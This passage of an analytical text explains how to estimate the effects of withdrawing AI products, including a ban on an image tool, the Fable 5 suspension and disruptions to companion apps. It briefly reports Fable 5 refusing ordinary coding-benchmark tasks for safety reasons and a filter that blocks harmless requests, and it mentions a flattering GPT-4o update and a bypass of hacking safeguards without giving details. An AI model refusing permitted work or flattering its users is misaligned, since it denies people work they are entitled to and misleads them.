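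16 fewer reports / 40,000 fewer users = 0.0004, or 0.4 fewer weekly reports per 1,000 people who stopped

The division is valid only if, among other things, the ban caused the change in use, so that change needs a comparison group just as the change in reports does. If South's share had risen from 8 to 9 per cent, North's would presumably have risen to 11 per cent without the ban. The ban would then have reduced the number of users by 50,000, and the result would be 0.32 per 1,000.

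The estimate is also correct only if the ban reduced reports solely by getting people to stop. In the earlier example, the withdrawn tool led to 30 weekly reports before the ban, and a rival editor led to 14 after it. Suppose the people who switched had caused 20 of the original 30 and now cause 14 because the rival blocks more requests. The people who stopped had caused the other 10, so they would account for only 10 of the 16 fewer reports, and the correct figure would be 0.25 per 1,000. Publicity about the ban could cause a similar error by making victims more likely to report images.

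The ban also must not have led anyone to start using such tools. If 50,000 people stopped and news coverage of the ban led 10,000 others to start, the net drop would be 40,000 users, but the result would mix two groups who may behave quite differently.

Finally, the analyst needs an accurate measure of use. After a ban, people who use a VPN may not admit it in a survey. If the true share of users after the ban were 8 per cent instead of 6, only 20,000 people would have stopped, and the result would double to 0.8. A modest survey error can cause a large error in the result because the analyst is dividing by a small number.

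Even when all of these conditions hold, the result applies only to people who stopped because of the ban. The 60,000 who carried on may have been the most determined abusers or, just as possibly, professional photographers who needed an editor for work. Multiplying 0.4 per 1,000 by all 100,000 original users gives 40 reports a week, which could therefore be too low or too high an estimate of what a perfect ban on every such tool would prevent.

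The undivided figure of 16 is the right one for judging the withdrawal itself. A regulator can order a company to switch off a tool but can't make its users stop using similar ones. If most of them switch or use a VPN, the ban achieves less, and the 16 already includes that reduction. The divided figure is more useful for predicting the effect of another policy that would make a different number of people stop.

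### Habits and skills

Some responses take longer than finding another app. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) used browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to study people who started using chatbots, in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*. These users' web searches fell slowly, which Padilla and colleagues attribute to a period of learning. People who lose a chatbot probably also need time to get used to searching again.

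*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. The researchers recruited 11 people and dropped one who didn't follow the rules. Six of the ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and an English teacher. Participants avoided the tools voluntarily, and anyone who struggled could install software to block them. They wrote at least five diary entries a day, whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and gave an interview of about an hour afterwards.

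Participants said that searching the web had become tiring and that they often underestimated how long a task would take. One put work off until the study was over and stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, while another gave up on organising information. An English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Some asked other people for help, which they had previously avoided because they didn't want to be a burden. Two found this more useful than asking a chatbot. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

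The study has no comparison group and does not measure output, so it can't show how much these people lost. It is more useful as a guide to what a larger study should measure. If someone works late to finish the same number of reports, or sends rougher ones, a count of reports won't show the loss. Studies of AI withdrawals in the workplace should therefore measure working time and quality as well as output.

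How people joined the study also affects the results. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A voluntary study can therefore miss the weeks when losing a model would hurt most. But Oh and colleagues chose people who depended on these tools, and typical users would probably have found the four days easier. Participants also knew when they would get the tools back, which made it easier to postpone work.

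Italian developers had a longer interruption. Bonabi and colleagues report that the newest 25% of GitHub users, who lost the most output, did not fully recover in the four weeks after the ban, and suggest that it caused a lasting disruption to how these users worked. However, output after the ban was not significantly different from output before it, so the data are also consistent with full recovery.

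### Is losing a model the reverse of gaining one?

If losing a tool simply reverses the benefit of having it, studies of withdrawals and studies of adoption should produce matching estimates. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates the effects of adoption for more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. It combines public coding records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, and covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

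Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from the same week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because some were probably using other AI tools privately. But with matching across years, anything else that changed coding between the two years would count as an effect of AI. People may also adopt a tool when they are about to start a big project. To address these concerns, they checked whether adopters and their matches had different trends before adoption, and repeated the analysis for coding tools without AI.

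Their estimate for autocomplete is also broadly in line with a randomised one. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and estimated that an autocomplete tool raised completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

| Study | Change | Average over | Coding activity | Releases |
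|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonabi and colleagues | Lost ChatGPT for four weeks | Developers in Italy, users or not | −6.4% | Not studied |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Lost ChatGPT, first two working days | Developers in Italy who list an organisation | No clear effect | About −50% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Gained autocomplete | Adopters | About +40% | +10% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Gained all three generations | Adopters | About +180% | About +30% |

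A percentage loss is measured from the higher level of output, so undoing a gain of g means a fall of g / (1 + g). A 40 per cent gain therefore corresponds to a 29 per cent loss, and a 180 per cent gain to a 64 per cent loss.

The Italian fall of 6.4 per cent is still much smaller than 29 per cent, but it is an average over everyone in the sample, including developers who had never used ChatGPT. Assuming ChatGPT was as useful to its users as autocomplete was to its adopters, the two estimates would agree if the developers who lost access had been producing about 22 per cent (6.4 / 29) of the coding activity. With the experimental estimate of 26 per cent, that share would be about 31 per cent. Both shares are possible and nobody knows the true one, so these studies can't show whether losing a model reverses the effect of gaining one.

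The 50 per cent fall in releases is harder to explain. Undoing the 30 per cent gain from all three generations of tools would reduce releases by only 23 per cent, and that estimate includes agents much more capable than the ChatGPT of early 2023. The Italian result must therefore reflect something other than the loss of ChatGPT's normal benefit, such as a short delay while developers looked for a way around the ban, or chance.

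Lost skill is one reason why the loss from a withdrawal could exceed the original gain. Suppose a programmer made 100 changes a week before getting an AI assistant and 140 with it. After two years of relying on the assistant, she could make only 90 without it. Losing it would reduce her output by 50 changes a week, although gaining it had added only 40. If she regained her old skills after a few months, the loss would shrink to 40, so a study of only the first month would overstate the lasting effect.

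All ten participants in the diary study said that using language models had got in the way of learning or keeping skills. The junior developer said he was unable to find a bug. These are self-reports, not tests of ability, but they raise a problem for comparing the loss from a withdrawal with the original gain. Someone who learned to program with an AI assistant has no earlier level of unaided output from which to measure that gain.

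A company can become dependent in the same way by reorganising its work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools on different dates. After firms adopted agents, reviewing code took longer and more of the code needed revision. Such a firm might hire reviewers instead of programmers. If it then lost its agents, it would have too few programmers, and its output could fall below its pre-adoption level and stay there until it changed its staffing again.

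The backlog that agents create can have the opposite effect. Suppose agents and programmers together write 140 changes a week, but reviewers can approve only 120. After four weeks, 80 changes are waiting. If the firm then loses its agents, its programmers write 100 changes a week, and reviewers take another 20 from the backlog. Approved changes stay at 120 a week for four weeks before falling to 100. A study of approved changes over those four weeks would find no effect, even though the number of changes being written fell by 29 per cent immediately.

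Demirer and colleagues find that human effort and AI output are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. They attribute this to people limiting how much of the extra code reaches users, for instance because someone has to review it. Where people are already the limit, removing AI may have little effect on releases at first, even if it greatly reduces the amount of code. This is a good reason to measure several stages of the same work.

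Postponed work can make a loss look larger than it is. Suppose developers normally complete 100 tasks a week, put off 6 a week during a four-week ban, and catch up over the next four weeks. They complete 94 tasks a week during the ban and 106 a week after it. Output during the ban is therefore 6 per cent lower than before it and 11 per cent lower than after it. But over the eight weeks they complete 800 tasks, the same as they would have without the ban. The ban only delays some of the work, though the delay could still be serious for someone waiting for it.

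Users who reorder their tasks can make the loss of a model look smaller than it is. Developers who lose an assistant may turn to easy jobs they had planned for later and leave the difficult ones until it returns. If the analyst counts every task equally, output may hardly change for several weeks. The loss would appear only when the easy jobs ran out, which might be after a short ban had ended. Weighting tasks by how long they usually take, or following one type of task, would help detect the hidden loss.

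Italian developers showed little sign of catching up on postponed coding. If they had made up most of the missing work in the four weeks after the ban, their output should have risen to about 6 per cent above its earlier level. Instead it was 0.7 per cent below that level, with a standard error of 2.6 points. So at least some of the coding they didn't do during the ban was probably lost, or postponed for more than a month.

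## How competitors and developers respond: the Claude Fable 5 suspension

Companies respond to a withdrawal too. A rival may cut its prices or launch a product early, the developer may change the products it still sells, and firms that build software on the withdrawn model may switch to another. When these responses affect people in the comparison group, the estimate combines the effect of the withdrawal with the effect of the responses.

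### Two effects in one estimate

Each region's change has two parts:

North's change = change without the withdrawal + effect on North

South's change = change without the withdrawal + effect on South

If parallel trends holds, the change without the withdrawal is the same in both regions, so it disappears in the subtraction:

estimate = effect on North − effect on South

Suppose a company with a rival image editor sees the ban in North and starts a promotion in South, hoping to win over users who fear a ban there. Some people use the rival editor to make abusive images, which adds 3 weekly reports in South. Without North's ban, weekly reports would have risen from 40 to 41 in South, instead of to 44, and from 50 to 51 in North. The ban changed weekly reports in North by 38 − 51 = −13, but the method gives −13 − 3 = −16.

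The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the company whose tool North banned tightens its filters in South to avoid a second ban, which prevents 3 reports a week there. Weekly reports in South would otherwise have risen by 7, to 47, and those in North would have reached 57 without the ban. The true effect is −19, but the method again gives −19 − (−3) = −16. The recorded figures are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to find out what the companies did.

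The bias is often largest when the comparison group is a rival product. If 30 of an editor's 100 users move to a rival that also has 100, the editor loses 30 per cent of its users and the rival gains 30 per cent. The estimate is −60 percentage points, twice the true loss. A larger comparison group reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the 30 people spread out over four rivals with 400 users in total, the rivals gain 7.5 per cent and the estimate is −37.5 percentage points.

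Celli and colleagues point out that people in the treated group can also affect each other. If abusers in different North districts share images, each district's reports depend partly on whether neighbouring districts still have the tool. The −13 is then the effect of banning the tool throughout North, and a ban in a single district might achieve less.

A promotion that the rival had planned before the ban breaks parallel trends if it reaches only one region. It would have happened anyway, so it is not an effect of the withdrawal. Such a promotion can be difficult to distinguish from a response to the ban, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows.

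### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners had access to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the strongest of them.

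On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional safety filter.

The suspension is in some ways a good natural experiment because access ended suddenly and almost nobody expected it. The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, which has little to do with how much work ordinary customers were doing. But no country kept Fable 5, and customers had used it for only three days, too short for many of them to depend on it. The suspension might still have changed which company they bought from.

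### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from nearly every AI developer. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online study of the suspension, uses OpenRouter's data to total each vendor's weekly traffic. It measures traffic by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, in those requests.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
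|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 available | No | About three days | No | No |
| Total, trillion tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM's share | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

GLM is a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, which launched GLM-5.2 in the middle of June.

Between the release week and the last week of June, Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens, while all other vendors' traffic rose from 23.05 to 26.37 trillion. Comparing the changes in logarithms makes sense because the two groups differ so much in size. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, or roughly 1 per cent for small changes. Anthropic's traffic fell by 5.5 log points and the others' rose by 13.5, so the estimate, which is the difference between the two changes, is about −19 log points. Taken at face value, this means the suspension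 left Anthropic's traffic 17 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

GLM, which had 2.14 trillion tokens in the last week of June, accounts for nearly half of that rise. Without GLM, the other vendors' traffic rose by only 5.0 log points, and the estimate shrinks to about −10.

The choice of baseline week matters just as much. The week of 9 to 15 June includes only about three days when Fable 5 was available, and three full days of the suspension. If Anthropic's share rose above its previous 19.1 per cent only while Fable 5 was available, it must have been around 23 per cent on those days to average 20.7 over the week. Using the weekly average as the baseline therefore understates the drop. But many customers were probably trying Fable 5 out of curiosity, and some of that traffic would have faded even if the government had done nothing, so counting all of it overstates the suspension's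 effect.

Using the week of 2 to 8 June as the baseline avoids the launch but changes what the estimate measures. Customers didn't have Fable 5 in that week or in the last week of June, so the comparison shows whether Anthropic was worse off after releasing and losing the model than it had been before the release. The estimate is about −10 against all other vendors and about −2 when GLM is excluded.

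The GLM figures are also inconsistent. *Quantitative Analysis* gives GLM no share in early June, yet its daily data show the older GLM-5.1 receiving about 63 billion tokens a day, or more than 1 per cent of the total. The later shares match the daily figures for GLM-5.2 alone. The shares of the eight listed vendors add up to 99.9 per cent in the release week but only 95.2 per cent in the last week. Either all other vendors together grew from almost nothing to nearly 5 per cent in two weeks, or the totals began to include models that had been left out before. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would exaggerate the growth of Anthropic's competitors.

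One way to limit this problem is to compare Anthropic only with the six other listed vendors, which are DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Comparison group | Baseline 9–15 June | Baseline 2–8 June |
|---|---|---|
| All other vendors | −19.0 | −10.1 |
| All except GLM | −10.5 | −1.6 |
| Six listed vendors | −4.3 | +4.7 |

These estimates range from a substantial loss to a small gain. They are in log points, and rounding in the weekly totals alone could move each by a point or two.

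A rough permutation test supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's share fell by 15 per cent from the release week to the last week of June. MiniMax's fell by 28 per cent, Tencent's by 20 and Google's by 16, although the government had not suspended any of their models. A fall of this size is therefore weak evidence that the suspension hurt Anthropic.

The company also faced a longer decline in the largest laboratories' share of traffic. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that the closed models of the top four laboratories fell from 64 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026, even though their traffic grew nearly fortyfold. Relative to all other models, they lost about 2.3 log points a week on average. If Anthropic followed that average, the trend would explain 4 or 5 points of the −19 estimate and about 7 points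 of the −10 estimate measured from early June.

### Was GLM-5.2 a response?

Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) quotes Jie Tang of Z.ai calling the sudden restriction of frontier models "deeply regrettable" and arguing that science should be global. It concludes that Z.ai openly used the restriction as a selling point.

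Z.ai must already have been preparing the launch, because training a model takes longer than a day. It may have brought the date forward, and the news about Fable 5 probably attracted extra users. But GLM-5.2 also cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), so users had good reason to try it even without the suspension.

If the suspension caused all of GLM's rise, that rise is a spillover. The analyst should leave GLM out of the comparison group but still count the traffic Anthropic lost to it, because that loss is part of the suspension's effect. If GLM would have grown just as fast anyway, Anthropic would have lost some traffic to it even without the suspension. Leaving GLM out removes that loss from the estimate only if GLM took the same proportion of traffic from the other vendors. The suspension probably caused part of GLM's rise,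 so the estimates without GLM are better than those with it, though they may still be too large.

Rival launches are so common that most suspensions will coincide with one. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The leading versions from four developers each faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better rivals over their lives, more than one every two weeks. Once a frontier version is about a month old, its share of revenue falls by about 7 log points a week, or 19 log points over 19 days, even without a suspension. An analyst who followed one model instead of a whole vendor could easily mistake this normal decline for the effect of a withdrawal.

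Companies were also running promotions unrelated to the suspension. *The Agentic Pricing Wars* (Vaughan, 2026) describes OpenAI's offer of two free months to businesses that switched to its coding tool, Codex. The offer ran from 13 May to around mid-June, ending at almost the same time as access to Fable 5. Anthropic responded within hours of the offer's launch by raising the weekly limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, by 50 per cent until 13 July. OpenAI then ran a referral scheme for Codex from 11 to 24 June (Tinycore Studios, 2026). Both OpenAI promotions began before the directive, so they can't have been responses to it, but they could still have changed who used which tool.

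### Who uses OpenRouter, and what a token measures

OpenRouter's traffic probably overstates how readily the average customer moved to a rival. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as application developers who want to be able to switch models and can do so by changing one string of text. The traffic doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use Anthropic's own apps.

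Token counts are also a poor measure of work. OpenRouter warns in its documentation, *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, that each provider counts tokens in its own way, so one provider's tokens are not directly comparable with another's. Models also differ in how many tokens they need per task. *Quantitative Analysis* gives figures of about 42,000 for GLM-5.2, 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a customer moved 100 tasks from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5, Anthropic would lose about 4.1 million tokens and OpenAI would gain only about 1.6 million for the same work.

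Shares of spending and tokens can move in opposite directions. On Vercel, which runs a similar service, OpenAI's share of tokens fell from 12.5 to 10.3 per cent between May and June, while its share of spending rose from 13.3 to 16.1 per cent. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 to 61 per cent, but the June figure was about the same as April's, so the May figure may just have been unusually high. Monthly figures also mix the suspension with the days before it. Vercel's count of early use is more useful. Within four days of its release, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. Customers had taken it up quickly, but most were still using the older model when the suspension began.

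### What happened to Fable 5's users

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed the people who lost access. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model a programmer used. Hua found 297 GitHub users whose public pull requests named Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who named Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a project merged a pull request within seven days:

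Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β₀ × Before(i,t) + β₁ × Available(i,t) + β₃ × Restored(i,t) + e(i,t)

Y(i,t) is 1 if the project merged a pull request that user i opened on day t, and 0 otherwise. The constants a(i) and b(t) work as before. The other three variables apply only to Fable 5's users, and mark the two weeks before its release, the three days it was available before the suspension, and the two weeks after its return. The suspension is the baseline. Hua's main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃, which compares the periods when Fable 5 was available with the suspension.

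The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on the merge rate was +1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). β₀ is a placebo test that compares the period before release with the suspension, since nobody had Fable 5 in either. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). The difference between the groups therefore changed more between these two periods than it did when Fable 5 was released and withdrawn, though chance could explain both changes.

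The timing doesn't fit an effect of Fable 5 either. Its users named it in 82 per cent of their labelled pull requests in the first three days, but in 27 per cent after it returned, so any benefit should have been larger at the start. But the gain implied by Hua's figures is about 0.7 points in the first three days and about 2.2 points after the return.

The merge rate had little room to rise, since projects merged more than 90 per cent of pull requests in every period. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them merged 95 per cent. The result is good evidence against a large change in how often programmers finished and kept their work, but it doesn't show whether the work took longer or was worse.

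During the suspension, Opus 4.8 was named in 74.6 per cent of the Claude-labelled pull requests from Fable 5's users. This figure does not measure how much work stayed with Anthropic, because it excludes any work that moved to Codex or GLM. The share of all these users' pull requests that had a Claude label is a better guide. It fell from 16.5 per cent in the first three days to 6.7 per cent during the suspension, the same as before the release. These users therefore show no clear sign of leaving Claude Code compared with early June, which is consistent with the small OpenRouter estimates that use early June as the baseline.

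### Crowding on the remaining model

The suspension could also have affected Hua's comparison group. If many people moved to Opus 4.8 at once, it may have become slower for those who were already using it. Hua argues that the slowdown would affect both groups equally, so comparing them would remove its effect.

That is correct for comparing the two models, but not for measuring what the suspension did. Suppose losing Fable 5 lowered its users' merge rate by 1.4 points, and crowding on Opus 4.8 lowered both groups' rates by 1 point. The suspension would then have lowered the rate by 2.4 points for Fable 5's users and 1 point for the comparison group. The estimate would be −2.4 − (−1) = −1.4, which leaves out the crowding. A company deciding which model to buy would want the 1.4, but a government deciding whether to suspend one should want the 2.4 and the comparison group's 1-point loss. There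 is no direct evidence of crowding, but response times for Opus 4.8 in June would help to settle the question.

The comparison group may also include people who lost Fable 5. In Hua's check of merged Claude Code pull requests, only about 1 per cent named the model in their description. Someone could have used Fable 5 for three days without leaving any trace, and Hua would count them as unaffected, which would make the estimate too small.

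### The model that came back was different

Fable 5's return provides only weak evidence about the effects of its suspension, because the product, its price and its competitors had all changed. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until a cutoff date, initially 7 July, after which they had to pay extra to use it.

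Anthropic then changed the terms again, extending subscribers' access to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and later to 19 July. Willison (2026) linked the second extension to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a new rival of similar ability. Anthropic had also released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. If Fable 5's users did not return to their earlier habits in July, any of these changes could be the reason.

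### Automatic rerouting

Many companies use software that keeps a list of models and automatically sends each request to the next one if the preferred model fails. A company with such a list may lose a model on Friday evening and be working again within seconds.

Automatic retries can inflate request counts after a withdrawal, an error analysts can avoid by counting completed tasks instead. Suppose a company sends 1,000 tasks an hour to a model, and its software tries each task five times before moving to a backup. After the withdrawal, the logs would contain 5,000 failed requests to the old model and 1,000 successful ones to the backup each hour. An analyst who counted all requests would find six times as much activity, even though the company was still completing 1,000 tasks an hour.

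Even when a model is available, another model may answer some of its requests. Hua notes that in about one in five runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, Fable 5 refused for safety reasons and Opus 4.8 took over. This was before Anthropic added the stricter filter. Losing access to Fable 5 therefore has a smaller effect than replacing Fable 5's own answers with those of Opus 4.8.

Rerouting may also explain a brief spike in traffic to the older GLM-5.1. Its traffic jumped from 50 billion tokens on 15 June to 231 billion on the 16th and 345 billion on the 17th, just as GLM-5.2 was launching, then fell to 31 billion by the 20th. *Quantitative Analysis* suggests that software may have sent requests to the older model automatically, or that programmers may have tried both, but it has no logs to show which. In either case, an analyst using GLM-5.1 as a comparison product would have mistaken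 a temporary spike for growth in demand. Adding up traffic to all versions from the same vendor avoids this error but hides any movement between them.

Companies that did not lose access to a model may also respond to the suspension. A firm that uses only OpenAI might add Claude or GLM as a backup, test it with real requests, and perhaps keep using it for some of them. In a study that compares this firm's AI spending with that of a firm that lost Fable 5, the change would be a spillover. As with customers who hold a second subscription, analysts can estimate the effect separately for firms that had no backup beforehand, though there will probably be fewer such firms if suspensions are frequent.

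### Reducing the bias

An analyst can look for a comparison group in a separate market that the companies' responses can't affect. For North's image tool, this might be a country where the rival editor isn't on sale. That country must still have moved in parallel with North, which is harder to believe the more isolated its market is.

Because Fable 5 disappeared everywhere, an analyst would have to compare kinds of work instead of countries. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, so the analyst could compare Anthropic's share of programming with its share of translation, where a coding model matters less. But Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier version's share normally falls by 8.1 log points a week in programming and does not fall in translation. Over 19 days, the gap between the two shares would change by about 22 log points even without a suspension, more than any of the OpenRouter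 estimates.

Exposure mapping keeps the affected region but measures how strongly the withdrawal reached each part of it. In their general version, Celli and colleagues give each place an exposure score:

S(i) = Σ w(i,j) × D(j)

D(j) is 1 if place j lost the product and 0 if it didn't. The weight w(i,j) is how strongly places i and j are connected, based on distance, trade or shared users. Places in the comparison group with a score of zero are unaffected by spillovers from places that lost the product.

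Suppose the rival's promotion reached half of South. Reports rose by 7 in the districts it reached and by 1 in the others, averaging to South's rise of 4. Using only the unreached districts, the analyst predicts 50 + 1 = 51 for North and gets the correct effect of −13. The difference between the two halves, 7 − 1 = 6, estimates the spillover in the districts the promotion reached. This requires that reports in both halves were following the same trend before the promotion, and that the analyst knows which districts it reached.

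The weak point of this approach is the map of where spillovers reach. Celli and colleagues simulated a policy in 200 randomly chosen US counties, with effects that spilled over into every bordering county. They then analysed the results as if spillovers reached only counties whose centres were within 30 or 60 kilometres of a treated county's centre. As a result, they counted some affected counties as unaffected, which biased the comparison. Online promotions are even harder to map, because an advertisement can reach someone a thousand kilometres away.

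A third remedy is to use wider market units, so that spillovers stay inside a unit. If users move from one editor to another within North, a study of reports from all image editors in North counts both the loss and the gain. The analyst must still assume that no important spillovers cross between units. Wider units are also fewer, which makes the estimate less precise, and the result describes the whole market instead of one product. For Fable 5, the widest unit would be the world market for AI coding tools, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

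An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. It forecasts from a group's own past and treats the departure from that forecast as the effect. In the four blocks before the ban, North had 46, 51, 49 and 50 weekly reports. Using their average of 49 as the forecast gives an effect of −11, while a straight line through them predicts 51.5 and gives −13.5. In the example with the rival's promotion, the true effect is −13, and both estimates are closer to it than −16 because they don't use data from South, where the promotion ran.

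The forecast must accurately predict what would have happened without the withdrawal, which is harder over longer periods. It also can't separate the withdrawal's effect from that of anything else that reached North at the same time. If the rival had planned its promotion in advance and ran it in North too, an estimate based on the forecast would include the promotion's effect in the effect of the ban, whereas a comparison with South might have removed it.

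For Fable 5, the forecast depends heavily on where it starts. The top four laboratories' traffic grew nearly fortyfold, or about 4.7 log points a week. At that rate, Anthropic's 5.95 trillion tokens in the release week would have grown to 6.54 trillion by the last week of June, 15 log points above the actual 5.63 trillion. Starting from the 4.58 trillion of the week before the release, the forecast is only 5.28 trillion, 6 log points below the actual figure. OpenRouter's daily data go back to January 2025, so an analyst could fit Anthropic's own trend and check how well it predicted other fortnights. Weekly traffic on the whole service grew by 19 log points in one week of June and not at all in another, so the errors would probably be large compared with any effect of losing a three-day-old model.

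## Measuring harms as well as use

Traffic and output measure how much people used a product, but regulators usually order a withdrawal to reduce harm. Harm is harder to study than use because a change in harm after a withdrawal combines the harm the product stopped causing, any harm caused by losing it, and any harm that moved to other products or places.

Suppose North's regulator also bans an AI companion app, a chatbot that people treat as a friend or partner. With the app still running, 50 of every 1,000 users would have had a serious episode of distress in a given week, and the app would have caused 8 of those episodes. After the ban, losing the companion causes 12 episodes, and a less careful rival that some users move to causes 3:

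50 − 8 + 12 + 3 = 57

A perfect difference-in-differences study would find a rise of 7 episodes per 1,000 users. That is the correct net effect for that week, but readers could easily mistake it for proof that the app had been protecting people. If losing the app causes only 1 episode a week six months later, the total is 50 − 8 + 1 + 3 = 46, so the ban has reduced distress by 4 episodes a week per 1,000 users.

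This problem is smaller for North's image tool, because most victims of abusive images are not the people who lost the tool. A photographer who loses income won't appear in the abuse reports. With a companion app, the same person can suffer from using it and from losing it, and both appear in the same measure of distress.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the risk of being discontinued as a harmful trait of the product. On that view, the 12 episodes are partly a delayed harm from launching the app, since most companion apps will probably close one day. A regulator should then compare the distress from a ban now with the distress from a later closure, which could be greater if the app has more users by then.

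### Thirty disruptions on companion platforms

The broadest evidence on distress after such a loss comes from Do and colleagues, who listed 30 disruptions. Eleven were withdrawals of a service, a model or a character. The rest included message limits, stricter content rules and changes to the underlying model. Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough Reddit posts to analyze. Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums about the affected products, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it.

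They used four classifiers, which other researchers had trained on forums about depression, anxiety, stress and suicide, to measure the share of posts each day that expressed each problem. Another classifier did the same for loneliness. For grief, they used a list of words typical of grief forums and scored how pleasant ("valence") and how emotionally intense ("activation") the words were.

Their model is an interrupted time series with three comparison forums added:

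Y(i,t) = a(i) + g(i) × t + Σ λ(i,c) × Control(c,t) + θ(i) × After(t) + ψ(i) × DaysSince(t) + e(i,t)

Y(i,t) is the outcome for event i on day t, with shares converted to log-odds. The constant a(i) is the usual level, and g(i) is the trend before the event. Control(c,t) is the same outcome in comparison forum c, which covers films, mental health or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. θ(i) is the immediate jump when the disruption begins, and ψ(i) is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates all 19 events together and pulls each event's jump towards the average for events with similar characteristics.

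An interrupted time series with a control differs from difference-in-differences mainly in how it uses the comparison forums. In the image-tool example, difference-in-differences subtracts all of South's rise of 4 and gives an effect of −16. Suppose that reports in North had previously moved only half as much as reports in South, and that there was no other trend. An interrupted time series with South as the control would then set λ to 0.5, predict 50 + 0.5 × 4 = 52 for North, and estimate an effect of −14.

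This is useful when groups share only some influences. But if day-to-day changes in distress in a companion forum hardly followed those in the comparison forums, the model would give the comparison forums little weight. A sudden event that upset people everywhere could then look like an effect of the disruption. The disruption may also affect the mental-health forum, because distressed companion users can post there.

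| Expression | Immediate change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Grief activation | +0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to +0.58 |

The percentages are changes in odds. If 2 per cent of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5 per cent rise in the odds would take the share to about 2.2 per cent.

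The intervals for suicidal expression and grief include zero. Do and colleagues report both effects as increases because they used a rule that allows, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the reported effects to have the wrong sign. The rule applies to the whole set of results, so it can include an effect with a more than 5 per cent chance of having the wrong sign if the others are more certain. Judging by the intervals, the chance that the true effect was a decrease is roughly 4 per cent for suicidal expression and 10 per cent for grief activation.

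### What makes a disruption worse?

Do and colleagues also compared events by "relational discontinuity", which is high if the change removed or severely restricted something users relied on to keep up the relationship. They rated the removal of GPT-4o as high and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as low, because users still had the same model after the update. The jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 per cent larger after events with high discontinuity (95 per cent interval 10 to 91), and the jump for loneliness was 35 per cent larger (3 to 77).

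The 46 per cent is the difference between events with high discontinuity and the others, so it does not mean that suicidal expression rose by 46 per cent. Of the 30 events, 22 had high discontinuity. If the 19 events in the analysis had a similar mix, the model implies that the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 23 per cent after events with high discontinuity and fell by about 15 per cent after the others.

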